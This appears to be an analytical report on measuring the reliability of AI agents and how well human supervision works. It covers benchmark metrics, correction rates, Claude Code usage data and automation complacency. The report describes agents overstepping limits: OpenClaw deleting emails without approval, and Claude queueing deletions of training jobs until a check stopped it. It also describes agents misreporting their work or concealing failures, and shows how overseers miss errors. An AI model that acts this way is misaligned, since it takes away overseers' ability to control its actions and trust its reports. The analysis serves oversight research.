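The success rate nearly quadrupled, while outcome consistency rose by less than a tenth. Across the study, Rabanser and colleagues report that agents able to solve a task often don't solve it every time, and that newer models have improved little in this respect.

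The raw results behind these scores look better for the newer agents. The paper describes five runs of each of the 26 tasks, or 130 in all, but none of the three success rates is possible with 130 runs. The rates match 16, 47 and 62 successes in 78 runs, or three runs per task, and the consistency scores also fit 78 runs. If each task was run three times, it is possible to estimate how many tasks each agent always solved.

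| Agent | Succeeded every time | Failed every time | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1 to 3 tasks | 16 to 18 tasks | 7 tasks |
| GPT-5.2 | 12 or 13 tasks | 7 or 8 tasks | 6 tasks |
| GPT-5.5 | 18 or 19 tasks | 2 or 3 tasks | 5 tasks |

The number of tasks with mixed results barely changed, which supports the group's claim. But Claude 3 Haiku was consistent mainly because it kept failing, and GPT-5.5 because it kept succeeding. An airline choosing between them would consider GPT-5.5 far more reliable in the ordinary sense of the word. There were also so few tasks that the difference in consistency between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 is only one task.

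The same problem affects the finding that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run. Smaller models may also score as consistent because they repeatedly fail the same tasks. In Princeton University's *Benchmark: GAIA*, the agent with the lowest success rate (12.9%) ties for the highest outcome consistency (0.84).

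### When conditions change

A robustness score is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 68% when users reword their requests scores 0.85. Because the score is a ratio, weak agents can also score high. Claude 3 Haiku's overall robustness on τ-bench was 0.98.

GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each instruction for the study, imitating the typos, abbreviations and half-sentences of real users without changing the answer to the task. In a separate test, the researchers changed the form of the data, for example by renaming fields or writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM. They also made tools fail with time-outs, server errors and garbled responses.

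Most agents scored close to 1 for tool failures and changed formats. Scores for rewording were lower, from 0.76 to 0.96 on the dashboard. The group finds it counterintuitive that agents handle technical faults better than changes in phrasing. Rewording hurt performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench. The group suggests this is because a customer-service agent on τ-bench has few valid actions to choose from, while an agent searching the web for GAIA can take many steps based on a misreading.

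The tool-failure test may have been too easy. It introduced a fault into 20% of tool calls, but in the paper's outline of the code, the test software retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so an error would reach the agent on about 2% of calls. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only some of the environment changes an agent would meet in use.

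### Whether an agent knows when it has failed

When an agent finishes a task, the group asks it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration measures how closely these ratings match the actual success rate. If an agent is well calibrated, tasks it rates at 80 succeed about 80% of the time. To calculate calibration, the evaluator sorts tasks into ten bands by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the success rate in each band, and subtracts the average gap from 1. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, which would be 0.5 if the agent guessed its ratings.

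An agent can do well on either capability or reliability and badly on the other. In this invented example, agents C and D each succeed on 70 out of 100 jobs.

| | Confidence in its 70 successes | Confidence in its 30 failures | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 70% | 70% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Agent D | 95% | 85% | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

Agent C is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a firm decide which jobs to check. Agent D is overconfident, yet a firm that learned to check every job rated below 90% would find all 30 failures without having to check the other 70 jobs.

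The study measures overall predictability with the Brier score, calculated as 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The score rewards both good calibration and good discrimination, but agents as different as C and D can get similar scores. In the actual GAIA results, the agent with the highest success rate, 79.2%, has a Brier score of 0.80 and a discrimination of 0.57. Another agent succeeds on 33.2% of tasks and has almost the same Brier score, 0.78, but its discrimination is 0.80.

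Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. The GAIA result is probably the study's most important negative finding for someone with limited time to check an agent's work. Better calibration helps that person estimate how many results are wrong, but only discrimination helps them find which ones. Agents also give their confidence ratings after doing the work, so the ratings can't be used to decide which jobs to keep away from them.

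### Why the overall score leaves out safety

Safety has a narrow meaning in the study: how often agents break the rules of their task, and how much harm this does. An AI judge, GPT-4o, reads the record of each run and looks for violations, such as opening a customer's account without checking the customer's identity. It rates their severity, which the group converts to a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The safety score is

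1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity of those violations)

GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of its τ-bench runs, with an average severity of 0.6, so its score was 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or 0.96. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of runs and scored 0.55. Across the study, the newest models commit far fewer violations than the oldest. Wrong charges and refunds are still the most common violations.

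The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because rare disasters would barely affect an average. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get an excellent score. They recommend treating safety as a separate requirement that good scores elsewhere can't offset.

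However, the safety score is also an average and has the same weakness. An agent that commits the worst kind of violation in 1% of runs scores 0.99, as does an agent that commits a minor one in 4% of runs. Anyone deciding what to delegate would need to look at the individual violations. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey that adopts the four dimensions, similarly notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. It adds two dimensions, recoverability and governability, for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory. Recoverability would matter in the billing job, where mistakes are easy to undo in a test copy but may not be in customers' accounts.

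### How much reliability has improved

Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability over 24 months of model releases, while success rates rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The group thinks open-ended tasks may give agents more ways to fail.

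Gains in reliability look small partly because of the scale. The dashboard's lowest-ranked agent has a success rate of 16.7% and an overall reliability of 0.69, and its highest-ranked agent has 74.6% and 0.87, so success rates had far more room to rise. The top agent has 70% fewer failures than the bottom one, and the gap between its reliability score and a perfect 1 is 58% smaller. By this measure, reliability still lags, but by less than a chart of the two scores would suggest.

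In their essay, the authors calculate that a straight-line projection would bring agents to perfect reliability in three years. They don't believe the projection, because they expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%.

The study also does not cover the latest models. In late November 2026 the dashboard still listed the same 15 agents, none newer than GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. It has no results for GPT-6 Astra, the model with a time horizon of about a working week, so these data can't show whether reliability has improved along with the recent jump in capability.

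### Whether enough capability would make reliability redundant

Two current agents with the same success rate can differ in whether anyone can predict their failures. An agent can also do well on a benchmark and much worse when users phrase the same requests differently. One objection to measuring reliability separately is that agents will be reliable anyway once they are good enough. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent, which would give the same result every time and could truthfully claim complete confidence, but they consider it irrelevant in practice because current agents are far from perfect.

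Capability and consistency begin to overlap well before an agent succeeds every time, though. For a given success rate, outcome consistency is lowest when the agent has the same chance of success on every task. That minimum is 0 for an agent that succeeds half the time, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. A large enough rise in accuracy must therefore raise outcome consistency, although the paper describes its metrics as independent of raw accuracy.

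The essay's authors argue that a 99% success rate isn't enough for high-stakes work that nobody reviews. An agent with that rate would still get 100 jobs in 10,000 wrong, and there might be no pattern to show which ones. They think reliability stops being a separate concern somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach that level. They list this among the judgements they could be wrong about.

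They also argue, less convincingly, that agents will stay far from perfect because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. Harder tests keep scores down, but a firm's own work doesn't become harder each time a benchmark does. An agent could become nearly perfect at moving billing systems while still failing half of the newest test.

Rabanser and colleagues think the reliability an agent needs depends on how it is used. People have widely adopted coding assistants despite their inconsistency, because a programmer normally reviews the output before it takes effect. In the group's view, an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when it works alone. For brainstorming, users may prefer an agent that gives a different answer each time.

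### Short tasks, one set of software and an AI judge

The biggest limitation for anyone delegating long jobs is that the tests are short. Agents had at most five minutes for each τ-bench task and ten for each GAIA question, so the results can't show directly how consistency changes as tasks get longer. The group lists reliability over hours or days as a subject for future research.

Two benchmarks are also too few to establish an agent's general reliability. Princeton University's *Agent: GPT-5.5* gives the model an overall reliability of 0.89 on τ-bench and 0.79 on GAIA. That gap is wider than the one between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 on τ-bench. Some agents could also open a file containing GAIA's answers, and others found copies online, but the Princeton group fixed this before publishing its final results.

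For each benchmark, the study used only one scaffold, the software that runs the model and gives it tools. The choice of scaffold can change results substantially. On another test, CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% in Claude Code, according to Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5*, and 42% and 33% with two other scaffolds, according to the university's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. The reliability study used the scaffold with the 33% score for GAIA. These are success rates, not reliability scores, but a firm using Claude Code has little reason to assume that the study's figures describe its own agent. Rabanser and colleagues plan to test Claude Code and Codex.

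The safety results depend on GPT-4o's judgement, and the group acknowledges that an AI judge may be unreliable too. The conversion from ratings to weights is also lenient. The judge's instructions class exposing personal data as high severity, rated 6 to 8 out of 10, but the formula gives everything in that range a medium weight of 0.5. Someone who considers a customer data leak disastrous would calculate a lower score from the same runs.

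## The view that trust is earned in use, and how corrections are counted

The Princeton study gave agents at most ten minutes per task, in software that many firms don't use. A firm can get evidence about its own agent on its own long jobs by letting the agent do them under supervision and keeping a record. On the view that trust is earned in use, an agent should start with little freedom and gain more as its record grows. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, describe such autonomy as "earned, not assumed". In their scheme, an agent learns one professional's way of working and moves up a level on each skill only when the evidence justifies it and a person approves.

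### The comparison with a new employee

Employers already let new staff earn trust through their work. An interview can't reproduce a job's unwritten rules, awkward customers and old databases, so a new bookkeeper first prepares payments for someone else to approve, later makes small payments alone, and after a year may run the payroll. An agent that moves billing code is in a similar position, because no benchmark includes the refund policy of the firm it works for.

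A firm can run a hundred copies of an agent at once and collect in a week a track record that would take a bookkeeper years to build. But the copies share the same faults, so a hundred clean records from them are weaker evidence of reliability than clean records from a hundred different people.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives three more reasons why the comparison with employees fails. An agent can change whenever someone updates its model, instructions, tools or memory, and part of its record then describes a different agent. It has no career or reputation to protect. An employer also cannot assume that it will recognise an exceptional situation and hold back, as a trusted employee might.

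An agent's record can also fail to carry over to a new setting when the agent stays the same. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her real email account and told it to suggest deletions but wait for approval. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the same procedure had worked for weeks on a test inbox. The real inbox was much bigger, and the instruction to wait was apparently lost when the software compressed the mail to fit the model's working memory. The agent started deleting messages without approval. The weeks of testing on a small inbox did not show what the agent would do when its memory filled up.

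Past sessions have some predictive value when the setting stays the same. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions with coding agents for problems that made a developer object. After a session with such a problem, the next session on the same project also had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without one. Some of that gap may come from developers who object more readily than others.

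### What operational maturity consists of

An agent's track record can't rule out surprises, so people who hold this view usually also rely on operational maturity. This means how well an organisation controls and checks what its agents do, mainly through limited permissions, staged release, monitoring, rollback and incident review.

Permissions limit the harm from an error that nobody predicted. In the billing job, the firm could let the agent read customer records but write only to a test copy. Singapore's framework for AI agents also starts with assessing and limiting the risks before deployment, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026). But limits only help if people keep them in place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but hard to maintain, because each new capability must be configured. By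 the summer of 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Staged release means giving the agent freedom in steps. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) proposes four steps. In the first, the agent only drafts actions. In the second, a person approves each draft before the agent acts on it. In the third, the agent acts alone while a person checks a sample, and in the fourth, it acts freely and people audit the results. Each skill has its own level, so a sales agent might assess potential customers freely but only draft contract terms. The agent can't change these levels itself. The hardest part of staged release is deciding how good a record should be before a skill moves up, and the proposal leaves this open.

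*Minimal Oversight* (2026) approaches that question mathematically. If T is the longest an agent can safely run between human checks, people have to check it at least 1/T times per unit of time (at least every four hours, if T is four hours). T rises when the agent or the people correcting it get better, when the work is simpler and when the model is stable, and it falls when the required quality rises. To estimate T, the firm still needs the kind of data discussed below.

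Monitoring means checking for problems after the work has gone live. If the billing firm had compared customer balances from the old and new code every night, it would have found the refund defect within days of the first refund, not after six weeks. Rollback means being able to restore the old code and data, although it can't recall an invoice a customer has already paid. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping both practices at every stage, even after people have stopped approving individual actions.

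In an incident review, the firm would ask why no test covered refunds, add one, and look for the same gap in the agent's other work. The review should also include near misses, which a record of actual damage would leave out. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand groups of containers and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. An automatic check stopped the commands.

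Some authorities would limit agents regardless of their record. In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks (*Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI*, 2026). Many firms have gone further, but Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports signs that some are reconsidering. In August 2026, 56% of surveyed organisations that deploy autonomous agents let them make some changes to live systems without human review, or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. A drop that large in one month may partly reflect a different set of respondents.

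### What counts as a correction

The record usually consists of successes and corrections, and the correction rate can change more than tenfold depending on which human acts are counted as corrections. The table combines Anthropic's figures for Claude Code with data from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study of almost 18,000 sessions by open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. The study's figures for interruptions and objections cover only Claude Code, while its figure for deleted code covers all the agents in the study.

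| Act counted as a correction | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Denying a permission prompt | 3% of prompts | Anthropic |
| Interrupting the agent | 4.5% of turns | Baumann and colleagues |
| Deleting the agent's code before committing | 30% of lines | Baumann and colleagues |
| Rejecting a plan | 39% of plans | Anthropic |
| Objecting after the agent has stopped | 46% of turns | Baumann and colleagues |

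Permission prompts mostly concern single routine actions, which partly explains a low rejection rate. Anthropic also suspects that many users approve them by reflex. A plan covers the whole job, and developers may realize when they read it that they want something different from what they asked for. If they reject the plan for that reason, the rejection counts as a correction even though the agent may not have made a mistake.

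Anyone counting corrections also has to decide how to count repeats. If the developer tells the agent three times to leave the invoice templates alone, that could count as one correction or three. The problem is common enough to matter. *Wink* (2026) examined coding agents that had failed to recover from misbehaviour and found that the most common reason, in 37% of cases, was that the agent ignored the instruction to change course.

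Other corrections never reach the log. Tang and colleagues count only problems that a developer mentions in the conversation, so they would miss the wrong setting that the billing developer fixed by hand. They think small coding errors are especially likely to be missed. Reverts, in which someone undoes work after accepting it, are easier to trace but may come weeks later. A fair comparison between two months has to count reverts over the same length of time after each month's work.

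Changes to the product can also make counts of corrections hard to compare over time. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A classifier now decides whether each action can go ahead, and the user sees a prompt only in unusual cases. Users will therefore deny far fewer actions, even if the agent proposes the same ones as before.

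### What corrections are divided by

Suppose a firm compares its agent's record in March and September. By September people are giving it longer jobs, so each task takes more turns and usually two sessions instead of one. (The figures are invented.)

| | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 20 | 10 |
| Sessions | 20 | 20 |
| Turns | 100 | 150 |
| Total task length | 40 hours | 80 hours |
| Corrections | 20 | 15 |
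| **Corrections per turn** | **0.20** | **0.10** |
| **Corrections per session** | **1.00** | **0.75** |
| **Corrections per task** | **1.00** | **1.50** |
| **Corrections per hour of task length** | **0.50** | **0.19** |

The correction rate per turn has halved, while the rate per task has risen by half. A manager who wants to know how much supervision a given amount of work needs should look at the rate per hour of task length, which has fallen by more than 60%. Someone deciding whether to leave a job running overnight should look at the rate per task, and preferably at the share of tasks that needed no correction, since all 15 corrections might have fallen on two or three tasks.

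The correction rate per turn is the easiest to calculate from logs but the hardest to interpret. A turn ends whenever the agent asks a question, so an agent that asked five pointless questions per job would add five turns to each job and lower its correction rate.

The choice of denominator matters in real data too. Tang and colleagues found 0.132 visible problems per user turn when developers worked with an agent inside a code editor, and 0.051 when they worked from the command line, where people tend to delegate broader tasks. The rate per turn was therefore 2.6 times as high in the editor. But command-line sessions have more turns, and the paper's other figures imply about 0.85 problems per editor session and 0.68 per command-line session, a difference of only 25%.

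These rates all count a ten-second fix the same as a lost afternoon. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) therefore measures the total time people spend intervening, including time spent writing rules beforehand, as well as the number of prompts they see. Few logs record that time, but it is closer than these rates to what a firm pays for supervision.

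### What a low rate can mean

If a user becomes less careful and notices half as many errors, the correction rate halves even though the agent has not changed. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) makes this point about officers who approve a system's recommendations. Their approval rates rise when the system becomes more reliable, but also when approving becomes routine. The paper recommends recording every rejection and the reason for it.

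*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) calls for more evidence that human approval is real, including how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. If the approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the firm's policy gives it.

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) examined 230 agent-written pull requests (proposed code changes) that public projects had accepted in May and early June 2026, and found that no human other than the author had reviewed 44% of them. Projects accepted 91.5% of Claude Code's pull requests, the highest share for any agent, but people had reviewed only a third of its accepted ones in the sample, the lowest share. Judging quality by acceptance rate would therefore rank the least-reviewed agent first. For Cursor, the figures were 66% accepted and 88% reviewed.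 Less review did not always go with higher acceptance, since Jules had both little review and the lowest acceptance rate.

Baumann and colleagues' data also show why fewer corrections may not mean fewer errors. In sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the code that developers kept, 65% of its output survived, compared with 56% where people and agents wrote the code together. By that measure, agents in the first group needed less correction, but a security scanner found about three times as many new vulnerabilities per thousand lines in their code. The projects may have differed, but Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the higher survival rate could reflect less scrutiny. To tell whether a low correction rate reflects fewer errors or less scrutiny, researchers also need to measure how many errors people miss.

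### What Anthropic found in Claude Code

Anthropic's February 2026 study is the most detailed account of how supervision changes with experience. It draws on Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish, and on a sample of 998,481 actions from its public API, the service that other companies use to build products on Claude. Anthropic sees only separate actions on the API. Claude classified the data because privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from inspecting it.

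The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but the longest turns got longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose over this range, from 5% of turns to around 9%, although the simplest version of the earned-trust view predicts that people correct an agent less as they come to trust it. Anthropic's explanation is that users who approve each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, while those who have switched off the prompts have to interrupt. The rise in interruptions therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent made more mistakes.

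That explanation is plausible, but the experienced users are also different people from the new ones. The comparison covers only users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People who found the agent unreliable had probably stopped using it long before reaching that number.

How much autonomy an agent gets also depends a great deal on its user's habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) describes a survey in which developers rated how much autonomy they gave agents for 11 kinds of work. Ratings varied much more between developers than between kinds of work. Testing was the most likely to get high autonomy, yet 12% of respondents still supervised it closely.

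Anthropic also found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Besides offering a choice of approaches, it stopped to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21% of stops), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for passwords or access (12%) and get approval (11%). People interrupted Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17% of interruptions. Anthropic treats the agent's questions as a form of oversight, but warns that they may be unnecessary or come at the wrong moments.

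In the API data, about 80% of actions came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a human in some way. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. These figures for human involvement are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected it where there was none.

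Anthropic counted single actions, which makes irreversible steps look rarer than if it had counted jobs. If an agent edits 500 files and then emails a customer on every job, only 0.2% of its actions are irreversible, but every job includes one. The 0.8% in Anthropic's sample amounts to about 8,000 actions.

### Whether models can handle more autonomy than they get

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Part of its evidence is that the longest turns grew smoothly from October to January. Anthropic argues that if better models were the only cause, turn length should have jumped with each release. The gradual rise suggests that users were also learning to trust the models they already had.

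The argument is weaker than it looks, because a sudden improvement in capability could produce a gradual rise in turn length. Users don't all switch to a new model on the day it comes out, and those who switch right away need time to discover what it can do.

Later data from jellyfishresearch, in *AI Agent Autonomy*, are less smooth. With Claude Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile of turn length held at roughly 70 to 100 minutes. With Opus 4.7, it spiked above 150 minutes during early adoption and settled near 90 by late April 2026. Because the jump was temporary, it looks more like users experimenting with a new model than a lasting increase in what they delegated. Some of the longest turns were also mostly waiting. One agent ran for more than three hours because an automated build hadn't finished.

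Changes in who uses the product can also affect the figure. Claude Code's longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while its number of users doubled. Anthropic suggests that newcomers and a return from holiday projects to ordinary work may explain the fall. If so, similar changes could have contributed to the autumn rise. The fall still supports Anthropic's narrower claim that turn length doesn't depend only on capability, since the models hadn't become worse.

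The other evidence for an overhang comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, their success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 per session to 3.3. Better results with fewer corrections are what earned trust should look like, but the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention figure appears to cover all sessions. Interventions per session would also have fallen by 39% if sessions had become 39% shorter. Claude judged whether each task had succeeded, so any failure it mistook for a success would raise the success rate.

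Better models could also explain the fall in interventions, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 during those months. The mix of jobs may have changed too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions by Claude Code users, found that the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026.

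None of this rules out an overhang. Fewer interventions and more success show improvement under the supervision people chose, but an overhang is a claim about what would happen with less supervision. Testing it would require comparing one model's results under different levels of oversight. It would also require defining "handle", because a user who can tolerate one failure in two can give an agent far more freedom than a user who can tolerate one in a thousand.

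### What later field data add

Baumann and colleagues studied Claude Code independently, using data from February to September 2026. Their turn lengths resemble Anthropic's, with a median of about 20 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes. But Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it, whereas Anthropic had found the reverse. The Stanford sample consists of early adopters working on public code, and the two research groups may have classified stops differently. Neither result is therefore a safe guide to other workplaces, and a firm that relies on its agent to ask when unsure should check whether it does.

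In the same data, autonomy grew without a matching fall in corrections. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the code that developers kept rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months, while the interruption rate stayed about the same. Tang and colleagues, whose data run from February 2025 to April 2026, did find that visible problems per turn declined. Part of that decline may come from a larger share of command-line sessions in the later data, since these have fewer visible problems per turn. A growing share of the remaining problems involved agents breaking explicit instructions or misreporting their own work. Misreporting is a particular problem for the earned-trust view, because users often rely on the agent's report to decide whether to look more closely.

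OpenAI's data are better evidence than a smooth trend that people underuse their agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared Codex users inside and outside the company during one week in June. About 67% of users in other organisations never had two agents working at once, compared with 11% of OpenAI's staff, and 29% of OpenAI's staff ran five or more at some point. Johnston and colleagues argue that if only the model's capability mattered, usage would look similar wherever the same model was available. They point instead to access to files, workers' skills and review procedures. But OpenAI's staff are unusually expert and have no usage limits, and running more agents doesn't show that the extra work was correct.

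Users' expertise affects results as well as habits. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, Claude took about five actions per prompt from a novice at the task and about 12 per prompt from an expert. Sessions with novices ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time. For users with intermediate or greater expertise, the figure was 28% to 33%, after Anthropic adjusted for the kind and value of the work. The billing agent's record under a developer who knows payment systems is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform under a colleague who doesn't.

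## The view that human checking misses too much to vouch for an agent

The developer who delegated the billing job made three corrections and missed the refund defect. A log of that session would show an attentive user and a finished task, but not the defect. Some researchers think many records of agents' work omit errors in this way, because people catch only some of an agent's errors and rarely know what share. If they are right, neither few corrections nor many approvals are good evidence that the work is correct.

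*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues for this view at length. Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face and Samir Passi of the research institute Data & Society published it in August 2026. As a position paper, it draws on other people's experiments. It argues that the design of current agents makes oversight hard, and that long use of automation weakens the skills that oversight needs.

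### Why agents are hard to oversee

Someone who uses an agent to get a task done also has to judge whether each step is correct and safe and foresee what it might lead to. But an agent produces reasoning, plans, tool calls and results faster than a person can read them. The user may be unable to find out even something as simple as why the agent changed its plan. Relying on the agent's own summary isn't always safe, because agents sometimes misreport what a tool returned or conceal a failure. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this overload "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before any particular failure gets past the user.

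People cope by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The second assumption let the refund defect through. People also tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and are more likely to agree with an answer if they see it before forming their own.

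The paper's claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" includes damage to skills, which happens more slowly. A developer who delegates all database work gets little practice at it and gradually becomes a worse judge of it. Someone who delegates a kind of work from the start may never learn enough to check it.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they don't measure it. Developers often train models on human approval and judge agents partly by how often users reject their work. If tired users approve whatever reads well, training could favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking.

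The evidence for the rest of the argument is uneven. Studies of developers using coding agents support the claims about overload and shortcuts, but the evidence that skills decline comes largely from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, and from users' reports of losing concentration.

### What research on earlier automation found

The idea that automation weakens its own supervisors is more than forty years old. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants and aircraft cockpits where engineers had automated whatever they could and left human operators to monitor the machinery and take over when it failed. She argued that people can't monitor machinery well, and that a person who only monitors it loses the skills needed to take over.

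Experiments on vigilance have shown that even a highly motivated person can't stay alert for more than about half an hour while watching a display on which very little happens. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. It is also odd to ask the operator to judge whether an automatic controller is doing the job well, when engineers installed it because it does the job better than the operator.

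An operator who has to take over from an automated system is out of practice and short of information. Operators of manually run plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been monitoring has to act without that preparation, probably in unusual circumstances, since something has gone wrong. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation wouldn't have. Software firms may be in a similar position now if their best reviewers learned to program before agents existed.

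Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". An agent that keeps adjusting its code until every test passes can instead hide a fault, because no failed test is left to make a person look again.

Later researchers called this loss of attention "complacency", in which people monitor an automated system less than they should and miss its failures. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices and is more likely when the system is highly reliable. It describes an experiment in which people noticed more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the same task by hand. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that clinicians are least likely to catch a system's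 errors when the system has generally been reliable and they are handling several tasks near the end of a shift.

Complacency can cancel out an improvement in the agent. Suppose an agent gets ten jobs in a hundred wrong and its user catches four, so that six wrong jobs get through. The firm switches to a better agent, which gets only seven wrong. The user sees fewer failures, relaxes and catches one. Six wrong jobs still get through, although the agent has improved and needs fewer corrections. (These figures are invented.)

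### What a falling number of corrections can hide

A simple equation shows what a count of corrections consists of:

C = E × d + N

C is the number of corrections in a unit of work, such as a session. E is the number of errors the agent made, d is the detection rate, and N is the number of interventions that corrected no error. The equation assumes that the user corrects each noticed error exactly once. Logs record C but usually not E, d or N.

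Interruptions that correct no error can be a substantial part of the total. In Anthropic's sample of Claude Code interruptions, 7% came from users who had already received enough help, 7% from users who wanted to take the next step themselves, and 5% from users who had changed their requirements. At least 19% of the interruptions therefore corrected no error.

Interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session in late 2025, but this does not by itself show that the agent made fewer errors. Suppose every intervention corrected an error, and the staff noticed 17% of errors at first and 10% later. By the equation, the agent would have made about 32 errors per session at first (5.4 / 0.17) and 33 later (3.3 / 0.10), so corrections would have fallen by 39% without any fall in errors. The two detection rates are illustrative, not measurements of Anthropic's staff.

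The next table, also invented, starts from 5.4 corrections per session and gives three changes that would each reduce the number to 3.3.

| | Errors | Detection rate | Errors corrected | Other interventions | Total corrections | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At first** | 10 | 30% | 3.0 | 2.4 | **5.4** | 7.0 |
| **Agent makes fewer errors** | 3 | 30% | 0.9 | 2.4 | **3.3** | 2.1 |
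| **User notices fewer errors** | 10 | 9% | 0.9 | 2.4 | **3.3** | 9.1 |
| **User interferes less** | 10 | 30% | 3.0 | 0.3 | **3.3** | 7.0 |

These cases look the same in a log that contains only the total, although one leaves more than four times as many errors in the work as another. The equation doesn't make the pessimistic reading more likely, though. If users were as attentive as before, and as likely to intervene unnecessarily, corrections fell because errors fell. Finding out which happened requires measuring the detection rate.

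### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

Anthropic measured how often people miss one kind of error, a dangerous command, and published the results in August 2026, when it announced that an automated check would replace most permission prompts in Claude Code. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the automated check.

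The testers refused 13.6% of the commands, and the automated check blocked 89%. The published counts are enough to work out how often the two agreed.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
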